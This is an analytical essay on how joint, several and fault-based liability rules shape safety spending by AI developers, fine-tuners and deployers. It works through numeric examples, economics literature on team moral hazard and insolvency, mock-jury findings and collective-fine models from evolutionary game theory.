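The EU's product liability rules don't let a firm avoid liability by proving that it took due care, but a country could get much of the effect of a negligence rule by dividing recourse according to fault. Suppose the three firms split the damages equally if each spends 100 on safety, but a firm that alone spends less must reimburse the others in full. A firm's total cost is then about 233 if all three spend 100, but 504 if it alone drops to 64. The patients receive full compensation in both cases, and each firm has a strong reason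 to spend 100. If the country always divided recourse equally, each firm would spend only 11.1.

### When nobody can tell who fell short

*Moral Hazard in Teams* (Holmstrom, 1982) studies teams in which each member chooses how hard to work, but only the team's total output can be seen. If pay can depend only on that output, and the payments must add up to exactly what the team produced, no pay scheme gets every member to work at the level that is best for the team as a whole.

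The proof in *Moral hazard in teams* (Border, 2004) carries over to liability. If three firms each spend 100 on safety and one cuts its spending by 1, expected harm rises by about 1. To deter the cut, that firm's expected bill must rise by at least 1. Since nobody knows which firm made the cut, all three bills must rise by at least 1, for a total of at least 3. But the firms are dividing the actual damages, which rose by only about 1. The gap widens with more firms. The proof also covers formulas with jumps and thresholds, so a cleverer formula for splitting the damages would not help.

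Joint and several liability with contribution divides a single damages award among the firms. Therefore, when courts cannot tell which firm fell short, no division of the award can lead all the firms to spend the best amount on safety.

A penalty can give each firm enough reason to invest in safety if the firms' combined payments may exceed the harm. The simplest version charges every firm the full damages. Each firm then gains the whole benefit of its own safety work and spends 100, whatever it expects the others to do. Expected payments come to 1,200 while the patients lose 400, so the other 800 has to go to someone outside the group, such as the state. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a related proposal by the economists Miceli and Segerson, under which each firm pays for the additional damage it causes and total payments can also exceed the victim's loss. The drawback is that even careful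 firms would each bear 500 in spending and penalties in the example, and some might withdraw a product that does more good than harm.

Border describes a scheme that need not cost careful members anything. All members are paid if output reaches the best level, and none are if it falls short. For the chatbot, a regulator could fine all three firms whenever the finished product's expected harm exceeds 400. A fine slightly above 100 for each firm would be enough to deter neglect, because no firm can save more than 100 by neglecting safety, and the firms would never pay it if the product met the target.

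This cheaper scheme works only if the firms trust one another to comply. A firm that expects its partners to spend nothing would need to spend 900 alone to reach the target, so it would rather spend nothing too and pay the fine. The regulator also has to measure expected harm, because if it waited for accidents, it would fine some careful firms and miss some careless ones that were lucky. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, adds that Holmstrom's remedy does not generally work when members dislike risk. Among schemes whose payments must add up, Rasmusen finds that a "massacre" contract, which punishes all members but one when the outcome is bad, gives the best result over the widest range of cases, but a court seems very unlikely to order one.

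### Fees between a developer and its customers

Firms can also bargain over safety before anything goes wrong. If the three firms that split the damages equally each agreed to spend 100 on safety, the total cost to each would fall from 278 to 233. But a firm that secretly went back to spending 11.1 would lower its own total cost further, to 189. So the agreement lasts only if the firms can check one another's work or if the product's price somehow rewards the extra spending.

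Tsoy models one developer and many competing downstream firms to examine how far prices do this. The developer first decides how much safety training to give its AI model. Each downstream firm then bargains with the developer over an access fee. The firms next choose how much safety training to add, and then how much to sell. At each step, the developer and the firms anticipate the later steps.

Each firm and the developer bargain over how to divide the gain from their deal, taking all other deals as given. A safer model is worth more to the firm, so the firm pays a higher fee. But the developer has already paid for the training before they bargain, so how much of the benefit it recovers depends on its bargaining power.

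Suppose 100 firms pay by subscription, the developer has half the bargaining power, a training example costs the same whoever collects it, and each firm wants a safety level of 60. By the earlier formula, n examples from the developer are worth √n of a downstream firm's own. Under Tsoy's formulas, the developer trains on 625 examples, which are worth 25 to each firm, and each firm adds 35 of its own. The industry's total cost would be lowest with 2,500 examples from the developer and 10 from each firm.

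The chatbots are equally safe in the two cases, but the industry collects 4,125 examples when 3,500 would have been enough. The developer's underinvestment makes products less safe only if the downstream firms do no safety training of their own and so don't make up the shortfall. That is more likely when the developer serves many firms, because its training then does so much that theirs would add little. Tsoy finds that the developer invests more when it charges a subscription than when it charges by the amount of text processed.

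Tsoy's Appendix C.1 makes the developer liable for accidents alongside the downstream firms, and the result depends on whether this liability is new. If the law moves part of the downstream firms' existing liability to the developer, every firm's safety spending and profit stay the same. The developer raises its fees by exactly enough to cover its new costs.

If the law instead adds liability that nobody had before, safety spending can rise or fall. Liability for accidents that training can prevent makes training more valuable, but liability for unavoidable accidents makes the product less profitable, and firms that sell less have less reason to invest. In the model, spending rises or falls with the avoidable accident cost multiplied by the gap between the most a customer would pay and the unavoidable cost per unit. If the new liability raises the avoidable cost by 50 percent and narrows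 the gap by 5 percent, the result rises by about 43 percent and the firms spend more. If it raises the avoidable cost by only 2 percent and narrows the gap by the same 5 percent, the result falls by about 3 percent and they spend less.

The result about moving existing liability relies on a change Tsoy makes for the appendix, where the developer and each downstream firm bargain over the firm's safety training together with the fee. Without that change, a firm that had passed half of its liability to the developer would weigh only its remaining half when deciding how much training to add. Fees can therefore cancel a change in the law only if the parties can also agree on who does what.

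### Safety standards that fall on one firm

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, reach a more worrying result about rules aimed at one part of the chain, though they model minimum safety standards rather than liability. In their model, a developer sets a product's initial level of safety, and a fine-tuner may then raise it. The two firms agree at the start how to split the revenue, which grows with the final level of safety. Each firm's cost is the square of the safety it adds.

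Suppose a developer and a fine-tuner split the revenue equally, and each unit of safety brings in one unit of revenue. Without regulation, each firm adds 0.25 units of safety, for a total of 0.5, and makes a profit of about 0.19. If a regulator then requires the fine-tuner to deliver a product with at least 0.49 units of safety, slightly less than the firms already achieve, the developer can stop work on safety altogether, because the fine-tuner must reach 0.49 by itself and still makes a profit of 0.005 by doing so. The developer's profit rises to 0.245, while the product's safety falls from 0.5 to 0.49.

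Some weak standard has this effect under any fixed revenue split that gives both firms a share. Standards for both firms can have the opposite effect. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the fine-tuner must bring the product to 1, safety doubles and each firm's profit rises to 0.25. The firms would have liked to promise each other this much effort, but without the rule the fine-tuner would have cut back once the developer had done its part.

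In Tsoy's model, standards do not backfire in this way. A standard below what downstream firms already achieve changes nothing, and a stricter one never lowers the developer's investment. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain seems especially important. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer's share of revenue is fixed before it does any safety work, so it gains nothing by saving the fine-tuner effort. In Tsoy's, the developer negotiates its fee afterwards and can charge for part of that saving.

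Both kinds of contract are plausible for AI products, so a rule that puts the whole duty on deployers or fine-tuners is somewhat risky. Negligence law could create a similar problem if courts held fine-tuners to a standard of care but rarely examined developers. Under a rule that exposes both to liability, as the EU's does, the developer at least cannot be sure that its partner will deal with the problem alone.

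### When contracts can undo the law's allocation

Buyers pay for safety only if they can recognise it. Suppose the pharmacy alone is liable and can see how much the developer spends. If the developer spends 100, it prevents harm of 200, so the pharmacy should be willing to pay it between 100 and 200 to do so. *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* (De Chiara, Manna and Singh, 2025) summarises an earlier study by Hay and Spier, which found more generally that making users solely liable can produce the best outcome if users can pay for the harm they cause and the manufacturer's safety investment is public.

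De Chiara and colleagues study a case where the developer's investment is hidden. A deployer decides whether to follow an AI system's recommendation and can pay to check it first. If the deployer alone is liable, the developer invests nothing to improve accuracy beyond what the technology offers for free, because it couldn't charge more for an improvement that no customer can see. The pharmacy's position seems closer to this case, since it cannot inspect the base model's training and may never see its test results.

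Making the developer liable gives it a reason to improve the system, but gives the deployer less reason to check the output. De Chiara and colleagues favour deployer liability only where getting the deployer to check is critical. They expect checking to matter less as AI becomes more accurate, so the better choice may change over time. They also consider a rule that makes the deployer liable unless it checked the output, in which case the developer pays. This gives the deployer a reason to check and the developer a reason to improve the system, provided a court can verify that the deployer checked.

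An indemnity shifts damages between firms just as a change in the law would, so its effect on safety depends on what the firms can observe of one another's work. Suppose the developer, fine-tuner and pharmacy bear fixed shares of 50, 30 and 20 percent, and the developer makes the fine-tuner cover its half. If the firms cannot observe one another's work, the developer's spending on safety falls from 25 to zero, the fine-tuner's rises from 9 to 64, and the pharmacy's stays at 4. Harm plus spending rises from 838 to 868. Under negligence the effect could be worse, because the indemnity removes the threat of liability that keeps the developer's spending at 100. Colorado's ban on some indemnities in discrimination cases guards against this. A contract could also do so by making the indemnity void if the developer skipped certain tests or hid their results.

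Safety can improve when a developer indemnifies its customers. In 2023 Microsoft promised to protect paying customers if someone sued them for copyright infringement over material its AI had generated. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise commits the company to work harder at avoiding infringement, since it will pay for its own failures. The promise also gives customers who cannot inspect the system some evidence of that commitment.

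Courts can also shift a whole loss without any contract. Dillbary reports that Landes and Posner considered accidents in which only one party, the one who can avoid the harm most cheaply, should take care. A court can hold both parties liable to the victim and then use indemnity to make that party bear the full cost. This would suit a flaw that the developer could fix once for every product built on its model. Because the developer would bear the whole loss, it would have the full incentive to prevent it, as long as it could pay.

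Firms with no contract between them have no fee to adjust. The pharmacy may deal only with the fine-tuner, so any payment for the developer's safety work has to pass through two separate agreements. A developer that gives its model away charges no access fee, so it can't raise one when the law makes it liable, and its users can't pay for a safer model through a fee. In those cases, the law's division of the damages probably determines what each firm spends on safety.

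## When a firm cannot pay or fault cannot be established

Damages beyond what a firm can pay give it no further reason to spend on safety. If one liable firm runs out of money, the victim bears the shortfall under several liability, while another liable firm bears it under joint liability.

### The insolvent deployer

Suppose a developer and a deployer are both at fault for an accident that causes $100 million in damages. The court assigns 80 percent of the fault to the deployer, a small company with $10 million in assets, and 20 percent to the developer, which can pay the full $100 million.

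| Rule | Deployer pays | Developer pays | Victim's shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several liability | $10 million | $20 million | $70 million |
| Joint and several liability | $10 million | $90 million | 0 |

The $70 million is residual liability, the part of the damages that the firm at fault cannot pay. The developer still has a right of contribution, but the deployer has no money left to pay it. Under the EU's product liability rules, the developer would owe all $90 million. In Texas it would normally owe only its own $20 million, because its share of the fault is far below the state's threshold for joint and several liability.

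When one of three liable firms cannot pay, someone also has to decide which of the others covers its share. Suppose the fine-tuner in the pharmacy case, with 30 percent of the fault, has no money. If the patient collects 100 from the pharmacy and the pharmacy can recover only the developer's 50, the pharmacy ends up paying 50 despite having only 20 percent of the fault. Nguyen and colleagues show from cases and statutes that American courts and legislatures more often divide the missing share in proportion to the remaining parties' fault. In *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, a 1983 California case, two solvent defendants with 10 and 40 percent of the fault had to pay 20 and 80 percent of the bill. By that method the pharmacy would pay about 29 and the developer 71.

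Economists call a party like the $10 million deployer judgment-proof, meaning that it cannot pay the damages it owes and so is not fully deterred by them. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of someone with $30,000 in assets, who will treat a $100,000 liability exactly like a $30,000 one. Such a party may take too little care, or may take up an activity it should have avoided. For example, an electric utility with $100 million in assets might build a nuclear plant that could cause billions in losses.

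Suppose the $100 million accident has a 20 percent chance if nobody spends anything on safety, and each firm that spends x million dollars on safety lowers that chance by 4√x percentage points. A firm that would lose S million dollars in the accident then spends (S/50)² million. If liability is strict and the firms' shares stay at 80 and 20 percent whatever they spend, the results (in millions of dollars) are as follows.

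| Situation | Deployer spends | Developer spends | Chance of accident | Expected harm plus spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best outcome, for comparison | 4 | 4 | 4% | 12.0 |
| Both firms can pay | 2.56 | 0.16 | 12% | 14.7 |
| Deployer has $10 million, several liability | 0.04 | 0.16 | 17.6% | 17.8 |
| Deployer has $10 million, joint and several liability | 0.04 | 3.24 | 12% | 15.3 |

Joint liability brings the chance of an accident back down to 12 percent, because the two firms together once more stand to lose the full $100 million. But the developer does nearly all of the extra work, and the deployer spends $40,000 under either rule. If the danger comes from something only the deployer controls, such as its decision to drop a pharmacist's review, the developer's spending may reduce the risk much less than the formula assumes.

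Shavell finds the problem less severe under negligence, where a firm that takes due care is not liable. Suppose due care costs $4 million, the developer takes it, and the deployer would owe all the damages if it alone fell short. For a deployer with $40 million in assets, taking less than due care would cost at least $4.16 million in spending on care and expected losses, so it takes due care. Under strict liability, the same deployer would spend only $0.64 million on care. A deployer with $10 million in assets takes less than due care under both rules, since doing so costs it only $1.16 million.

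Insurance could cover damages that a poor firm cannot pay, but the firm has little reason to buy it. If the deployer with $10 million in assets insured its full $80 million share, seven-eighths of the premium would cover damages it could not have paid anyway. In Shavell's model, a risk-averse party buys insurance only if its assets exceed a critical level, and a risk-neutral party never buys it. A legislature could require firms to carry insurance or hold a minimum level of assets, and *Minimum Asset Requirements and Compulsory Liability Insurance* (Shavell 2005) examines both remedies. Either may keep out small firms that ought to be in the market, and compulsory insurance weakens the incentive to take care when the insurer cannot observe how much care the firm takes.

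### What the developer does about a poor partner

Instead of making its model safer, the developer could charge a poor deployer more or refuse to supply it. In the example, serving the poor deployer under joint liability costs the developer about $14 million in safety spending and expected damages. If the deployer could pay its own share, the developer's cost would be $2.6 million. The developer would therefore want to charge the poor deployer about $11.5 million more, which exceeds everything the deployer owns. Unless the product earns a great deal, the developer will probably refuse the deal. Under several liability the difference is only about $1.1 million, so the deal is much more likely to go ahead.

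A developer's refusal to supply a deployer is sometimes the right result. If the deployer's product is worth less than the harm it causes, several liability lets it reach the market because the victims bear most of the loss. But a developer would also refuse an unusually careful start-up with a useful product and little capital if it had no good way to tell that start-up apart from careless ones.

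A developer could also get the deployer to take more care. If the deployer spent $4 million on care instead of $40,000, the chance of an accident would fall by 7.2 percentage points. Under joint liability, that would save the developer $6.5 million, so it would gain even if it covered the whole extra cost of just under $4 million. Under several liability, it would save only $1.4 million, less than the extra cost. *The Relevance of Law and Economics for Fire Safety* surveys the literature and reports a similar view about construction, favouring joint liability where one party is well placed to monitor the others, as a main contractor is with subcontractors, and proportionate liability where the parties act independently. A developer can at least cut off a customer who breaks the terms if it runs the model on its own servers, but not if it has released the model for anyone to download.

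Because of these incentives, the choice of whom to penalise matters even when the firms can bargain. In Tsoy's model of developers and their customers, fees could cancel out a transfer of existing liability from one firm to another. Findings of this kind rest on a general result that how penalties are divided among injurers does not matter. Pommey (2026) shows that this result fails when some injurers may be unable to pay.

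Firms can also reduce the assets they stand to lose. A developer that might have to pay its customers' liabilities could put its riskiest product in a thinly funded subsidiary. Klee and Kornhauser (2007), in *Comparisons of the Incentive for Insolvency under Different Legal Regimes*, modelled this response for firms that generate hazardous waste. In their model, greater potential liability led firms to expose fewer assets, though it could also lead them to create less waste. Under both joint and several liability and several-only liability, firms went bankrupt more often and created more waste than was best for society.

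### When the richer firm gives up too

Kornhauser and Revesz, in their work on insolvency, found that one firm's lack of money can lead a richer firm to neglect safety too, which they call a "domino" effect. The earlier formula for the pharmacy chatbot, in which the yearly harm is 1,000 minus 20√x for each firm that spends x, produces the same effect. Suppose that so many patients use the chatbot that the yearly harm is predictable, that the developer and the deployer each owe half, and that the deployer has no money and spends nothing.

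Under several liability, the developer does best by spending 25 and paying damages of 450, for a total of 475. Under joint liability it does best by spending 100 and paying 800, for a total of 900. But it can also spend nothing and go bankrupt, which costs it whatever assets it has.

| Developer's assets | Spends under several liability | Spends under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Below 475 | 0 | 0 |
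| Between 475 and 900 | 25 | 0 |
| Above 900 | 25 | 100 |

Joint liability works better when the developer is rich and worse when it is moderately wealthy. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither joint nor several-only liability is better in every case, whether the standard is strict liability or negligence.

The domino effect arises here because the developer can keep itself solvent by making the harm smaller. In the $100 million accident example, safety work changes only the chance of the accident, so whatever the developer's assets, it stands to lose at least as much under joint liability as under several liability. Joint liability therefore never leads it to spend less on safety. A chatbot that gives thousands of slightly bad answers resembles the landfill in Kornhauser and Revesz's model, while an agent that might wipe a hospital's records is closer to the single accident.

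Garcia, Jacob and Lambert (2021), in *Efficiency of sharing liability rules*, tested a case like the landfill one in a laboratory experiment. Participants chose safety investments for two firms that jointly caused pollution, without seeing each other's choices. Each firm owed half the damages, up to the value of its assets, and the experimenters varied the assets and whether liability was joint or several. As theory predicts, insolvent firms invested too little under both rules, while a solvent firm with an insolvent partner invested more than would be ideal if both firms did their part. Several liability gave the better overall result when at least one firm was insolvent, and joint liability did when both were solvent.

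The result for two solvent firms contradicts the theory, which predicts that the two rules have the same effect in that case. Perhaps participants were unsure that their partner would invest enough to stay solvent, and joint liability made them more cautious. The judgment about insolvent firms also needs some care, because Kornhauser and Revesz regard a solvent firm's extra effort as the best response to a partner that does nothing, if the firm can afford it. Garcia and colleagues recommend choosing the rule according to how well capitalised an industry is. For AI products sold by poorly funded start-ups, that would mean several liability, and victims would lose much of their compensation.

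### Accidents after American states limited joint liability

American states introduced most of their limits on joint and several liability between 1985 and 1992. If the old rule had made people more careful overall, accidents should have increased after states limited it.

Carvell, Currie and MacLeod (2009), in *Accidental Death and the Rule of Joint and Several Liability*, found that accidental deaths fell after states reformed the rule. The study used death certificates from all states between 1981 and 2004 to compare changes in states that reformed the rule with changes in states that had not, allowing for each state's own long-term trend. It left out car accidents, which many other laws affect, and drug overdoses, which rarely lead to lawsuits. The remaining accidental deaths, such as falls, drownings and fires, fell by 2.8 percent after a reform, with an estimated range of roughly 1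 to 5 percent. The same drop in every state would mean about 1,400 fewer deaths a year.

Several checks support the result. The decline was 2.1 percent for reforms up to two years old and 4.6 percent for those more than five years old, which fits people gradually learning about the law. Death rates did not change significantly in the two years before a reform. Deaths outside hospitals also fell, so better treatment of the injured is an unlikely explanation. The effect was concentrated among young children and people over 65 and was close to zero for working-age adults.

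However, Rubin and Shepherd's *Tort Reform and Accidental Deaths* (2007) found no significant effect of joint liability reform in the same kind of data. Carvell and colleagues say the results differ mainly because the earlier study counted drug overdoses and did not allow for separate state trends. Excluding overdoses and allowing for separate trends both seem sensible, but a finding that depends on those choices is less secure than the checks alone would suggest.

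Studies of medicine have found similar results. *First Do No Harm?* (Currie and MacLeod, 2008) examined millions of American births from 1989 to 2001 and found that joint liability reform reduced both complications of labour and caesarean sections, while caps on damages for pain and suffering increased both. Iizuka's study of hospital discharges from 1994 to 2007, summarised in *Evaluative reports on medical malpractice policies in obstetrics*, found fewer preventable complications after joint liability reform. The two studies are not fully independent because they rely on many of the same state laws.

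This is probably because joint liability had protected some of the people best able to prevent accidents. A surgeon has less to fear when a patient can collect everything from the hospital than when each defendant owes only their own share. Carvell and colleagues add that under several liability, a rich defendant has a reason to bring the others into court and show they were at fault. Even someone who cannot pay may take more care to avoid that. If so, the $10 million deployer might spend somewhat more under several liability than the earlier arithmetic implies.

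The model also shows why the effect could differ elsewhere. It assumes that under joint liability the richer party pays everything and recovers nothing. If courts can observe care perfectly and set the right standard, both rules work. If courts sometimes err, the result depends on how the parties' precautions interact. The following numbers illustrate this for two firms found careless by a court. Each should ideally pay for the harm it added, given that the other was also careless.

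| How precautions interact | Harm if one firm is careless | Harm if both are | Ideal bill for each | Several liability, equal shares | Joint liability, one firm pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | 30 | 100 | 70 | 50 each | 100 and 0 |
| Independent | 50 | 100 | 50 | 50 each | 100 and 0 |
| Complements | 80 | 100 | 20 | 50 each | 100 and 0 |

Precautions are substitutes if either firm's care prevents most of the harm. For example, either a fine-tuner's tests or a pharmacist's review could catch a dangerous answer about painkillers. Several liability then gives both firms too little reason to be careful. Precautions are complements if one failure does most of the damage. If the developer and the pharmacy both store patients' conversations, a leak from either exposes them, and a second leak adds little harm. Several liability then makes both firms take too much care. In all three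 rows, joint liability gives one firm too much incentive to be careful and the other none.

The evidence from the states therefore counts against assuming that joint liability makes everyone more careful, but it is less informative about whether an AI developer would behave like a hospital. In cases involving falls and births, a richer defendant may find it hard to control how careful other people are, whereas a developer can sometimes change its model, restrict how customers use it or cut them off. If the developer has that much control over the danger, making it pay all the damages could still prevent more accidents than splitting them.

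### When fault is uncertain

When a partner is insolvent, joint liability can also make a small share of the fault as expensive as a larger one. The developer in the $100 million example pays $90 million whether the court assigns it 20 percent of the fault or 1 percent, and nothing if the court assigns it none. Under several liability, it pays $1 million for each percentage point. Joint liability therefore gives the developer a strong reason to be free of fault and to keep the records that would prove it, but hardly any reason to make an improvement that would still leave it slightly at fault.

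Often nobody can establish what caused the harm. In *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (2024), van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung point out that someone whose bank login is stolen with the help of an AI system may never learn that AI was involved, and that causation is even harder to prove when several firms are in the chain. Sometimes a court knows that both defendants were careless but not which of them caused the harm. In the American case *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters fired in the same direction at the same time and one shot hit a third man in the eye. Carvell and colleagues report that the two split the damages equally. If one hunter had been penniless, several liability would have left the victim with half his damages, while joint liability would have made the other hunter pay in full for a shot he may not have fired.

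In *Insolvency and Biased Standards*, Stremitzer and Tabbach (2009) favour making each injurer pay the harm multiplied by the probability that its negligence caused it. A fine-tuner whose carelessness had a 40 percent chance of having caused a harm of 100 would owe 40. They find this rule preferable to other negligence-based rules when injurers may be insolvent and courts may set the standard of care too high or too low.

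Jurors may blame the AI system itself, which cannot pay anything. Nguyen and colleagues also studied this with their 199 mock jurors, who each judged two of four invented cases involving a fake kidnapping, a weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript and lost business data. The jurors first divided fault among the victim, the deployer, the person using the AI and the AI itself, then divided it again after learning that an AI system cannot legally bear fault.

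In the first round, 36 percent of the jurors blamed the AI in at least one case. Three of them gave the same verdict on the leaked manuscript and then reassigned the AI's 15 percent differently.

| | Victim | Deployer | User | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three, first round | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| Juror who moved it all to the deployer | 10 | 55 | 35 | – |
| Juror who scaled up everyone's share | 12 | 47 | 41 | – |
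| Juror who moved it to the victim and the user | 25 | 30 | 45 | – |

Of the 97 verdicts that had blamed the AI, 73 percent moved at least some of the AI's share to the victim or the user. That figure includes jurors who scaled up every other party's share proportionally, which is a reasonable way to handle the question. The better measure of a tendency to spare the deployer is the 27 percent of verdicts that gave the victim or the user more than proportional scaling would.

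Suppose the damages from the manuscript are 100 and the user has no money. Under the third juror's verdict, the victim would collect 30 with several liability and 75 with joint liability. Under the first juror's, the victim would collect 55 and 90 respectively. Joint liability makes up for blame shifted to the user, but the victim still loses the share of damages that matches their own blame.

Courts could avoid the problem by treating the AI like an employee, since American employers are liable for the whole share of fault that a jury assigns to an employee. Nguyen and colleagues describe this option but do not commit to it. In the leaked manuscript case, it would raise the deployer's share from 40 to 55 percent, enough to make the deployer liable for all the damages under a threshold like Texas's.

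Jurors rarely moved a party across a liability threshold, even when inventing a little fault would have let the victim collect from the deployer. Two of the cases were written so that the deployer had done nothing to cause the harm. Jurors who then learned of joint and several liability had put the deployer's fault at zero in 58 verdicts, and they changed only two of those, both to 10 percent. One of the two jurors now argued that the deployer could have trained the AI to ask about existing illnesses, and the other gave no reason. The experimenters did not tell jurors whether the user could pay, so a jury that suspected the user could not might be more tempted to invent fault for the deployer.

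Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care and unintentionally contribute to the same indivisible harm. They note that Nevada and Oregon, which generally use several liability for negligence, make similar exceptions for hazardous waste. They accept that the rule could burden smaller AI firms but expect the gains in safety and insurance to justify that burden.

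The experiment does not separate the developer from the deployer, because Nguyen and colleagues expect them to settle their shares by contract. Their example is Microsoft's Bing chatbot, built on an OpenAI model, where either company could honour a large indemnity. A deployer with $10 million in assets can promise to cover the developer's $90 million share as well as its own, but it could pay at most $10 million.

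## Collective fines and group size in the evolutionary public goods game

Fining defectors can sustain cooperation in a public goods game, but an authority often cannot tell which players defected. *Evolution of public cooperation in a monitored society with implicated punishment* (Chen, Sasaki and Perc, 2015) models an authority that fines the whole group instead. One of its examples is a Chinese nature reserve, where staff who detect illegal activity on a parcel of land fine every household in the group responsible for that parcel.

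### A fine on every member

The game is the basic public goods game, with random groups of N players, a contribution of c and a multiplier of r. The authority inspects each group with probability p. If it finds at least one defector, every member, including those who contributed, pays a fine of d. Chen and colleagues also let cooperators punish defectors at their own expense, but the effect of the fine is clearer without that.

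A contribution still has a net cost of c(1 − r/N). It can now save the player from the fine, but only if all the other members contribute too. If even one of them defects, the group is liable to the fine anyway. When a fraction x of the population cooperates, the chance that N − 1 randomly chosen partners all cooperate is x^(N−1). Cooperators therefore earn more than defectors when

dp · x^(N−1) > c(1 − r/N).

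The left side is largest when everyone cooperates (x = 1), so the fine can sustain cooperation only if dp > c(1 − r/N). If it is smaller than that, cooperators die out from any starting point. If it is large enough, the two sides are equal at the critical share,

x* = [c(1 − r/N)/(dp)]^(1/(N−1)).

Above x*, cooperators earn more and spread until everyone contributes. Below it, they die out.

Let c = 1, r = 3, p = 0.5 and d = 2. In a group of five, contributing has a net cost of 0.4 and avoids an expected fine of 1 if the other four all contribute. It is therefore worthwhile when the probability that all four contribute is above 40 percent, which requires more than 79.5 percent of the population to cooperate. If the population starts with 85 percent cooperators, everyone ends up contributing and earning 2 per round. If it starts with 75 percent, nobody ends up contributing, and players lose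 an average of 1 per round because the authority keeps fining them. Without the fine, they would have earned 0.

Full defection remains stable however large the fine d is, because a lone cooperator among defectors pays its contribution and is still liable to the fine. If the authority fined only defectors, each would save 0.4 but lose an expected 1 whatever the others did, so cooperation would spread from any starting share of cooperators. The critical share exists only because cooperators can be fined for other players' defections.

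### What happens in larger groups

The same fine of 2 works much less well in larger groups.

| Group size | Net cost of contributing | Chance that all the others contribute, if 90 percent of players do | Critical share | Fine needed to bring the critical share down to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.40 | 66% | 0.795 | 12.8 |
| 10 | 0.70 | 39% | 0.961 | 717 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 14% | 0.991 | about 891,000 |

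Part of the reason is that a contributor in a larger group gets back less of its own contribution, but the exponent matters more. Even if the net cost stayed at 0.4 in a group of 20, the critical share would be 0.953, because contributing saves a player nothing unless all 19 others contribute too.

Doubling the fine to 4 lowers the critical share from 0.795 to 0.669 in a group of five, but only from 0.991 to 0.956 in a group of 20. Inspecting every group instead of half would have the same effect, since only the product dp matters. Chen and colleagues found that more frequent inspections help more than higher fines, but in their full model an inspection can also trigger punishment by the other players. That punishment can give medium-sized groups the highest critical share, which conflicts with field data. Without it, the critical share always rises with group size.

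Chen and colleagues also found that a smaller fine for cooperators lowers the critical share. If cooperators pay half as much as defectors, contributing saves at least half of the fine, whatever the others do. In a group of five, the expected saving is 0.5, which is more than the net cost of 0.4, so cooperation spreads from any starting share of cooperators. The discount helps much less in larger groups, where the critical share falls only to 0.903 with ten members and 0.981 with 20.

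### From a fine to a shared bill

An authority that fines 20 firms 2 units each collects 40 units, but an injured person is owed the same damages no matter how many firms are liable. Chen and colleagues do not consider damages, so the version that follows extends their model and is not one of their results.

Suppose that if at least one firm in a group neglects its safety work, an accident happens with probability p and leads to a bill of H. The firms split the bill equally, as they would under joint and several liability with contribution in equal parts. Each pays H/N, which takes the place of the fine d. The condition for sustaining cooperation becomes pH/N > c(1 − r/N), which simplifies to

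N < r + pH/c.

With H = 10 and the other numbers unchanged, the limit is 8. The next table compares this rule with contribution by fault, under which the careless firms split the bill and careful firms end up paying nothing.

| Group size | Critical share, equal split | Critical share, contribution by fault |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.585 | none needed |
| 5 | 0.795 | none needed |
| 7 | 0.963 | none needed |
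| 8 | cooperation always dies out | none needed |
| 10 | cooperation always dies out | 0.286 |
| 20 | cooperation always dies out | 0.706 |

With eight firms and an equal split, the group's payoff would be 21 higher if everyone contributed than if nobody did, but cooperation dies out whatever its initial level.

When contribution is allocated by fault, the sanction is no longer collective. If only one firm is careless, its expected bill is 5, while taking care never has a net cost above 1, so full cooperation is stable in a group of any size. But a critical share reappears in large groups because many careless firms can split one bill. In a group of 20 where no firm takes care, each firm's expected payment is 0.25.

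In this version, the multiplier r must cover only benefits other than prevented damages, which H already counts. One such benefit is a reputation that brings the product more customers. If there are no such benefits, r is 0 and the condition becomes Nc < pH, which means that everyone's safety work together costs less than the damages it is expected to prevent. If damages equal the victims' losses, this condition holds exactly when the work is worth doing.

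So an equal split does not rule out worthwhile care in this model. Holmström showed that no division of a single bill gives everyone the right incentive when a small cut in effort adds only a little harm. But here one careless firm triggers the whole bill, and a fraction of it can be enough to deter carelessness. The firms still have to trust each other. With r = 0 and four firms, the critical share is 0.928.

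The critical share also depends on the assumption that a second careless firm does no further damage. Suppose instead that each careless firm causes a separate accident with an expected bill of 5, and the group splits every bill equally. Neglecting safety then adds 5/N to a firm's expected bill, whatever its partners do. With r = 3, cooperation spreads in groups of up to seven, whatever the initial share of careful firms, and dies out in groups of nine or more. The limit on group size is the same as before, but there is no longer a critical share.

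### When one careful firm is enough

Precautions in a supply chain, such as the fine-tuner's tests and the pharmacist's review, can also be substitutes. The snowdrift game models this situation. Several drivers are stuck behind a snowdrift, and all of them can go home if at least one shovels. Everyone gets a benefit b, and those who shovel divide the cost c. Each driver is tempted to leave the work to the others, but if nobody else is shovelling, a driver does better by starting, so cooperation never dies out completely.

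In *Collective punishment is more effective than collective reward for promoting cooperation*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2015) add a penalty that falls on every member and grows with the number of defectors. If F is the intensity of the punishment, each member loses F/2 when there is one defector and 2F/3 when there are two. In a group where everyone shovels, a player who stops saves c/N and loses F/2, so full cooperation is stable if F > 2c/N. With c = 1, F has to exceed 0.4 in a group of five but only 0.1 in a group of 20.

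Rewards for the whole group are much less effective in large groups because their intensity has to exceed (N − 1)c. When c = 1, that threshold is 4 in a group of five and 19 in a group of 20. But in large groups, collective punishment leads to full cooperation only if many players cooperate at the start. Otherwise, the population settles into a mixture of cooperators and defectors.

Group size has the opposite effect here from the one in Chen and colleagues' model because the players divide a single job. If the first defector triggered a fixed bill H that the group split equally, a defector would save c/N and pay H/N. Group size would cancel out, and full cooperation would be stable whenever H was larger than c. The shared job could be safety tests that a developer and its customers pay for together. The assumption of a single job fits less well when each firm has its own, as when the developer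 trains the model and the pharmacy writes its system prompt.

### Which firms belong to the group

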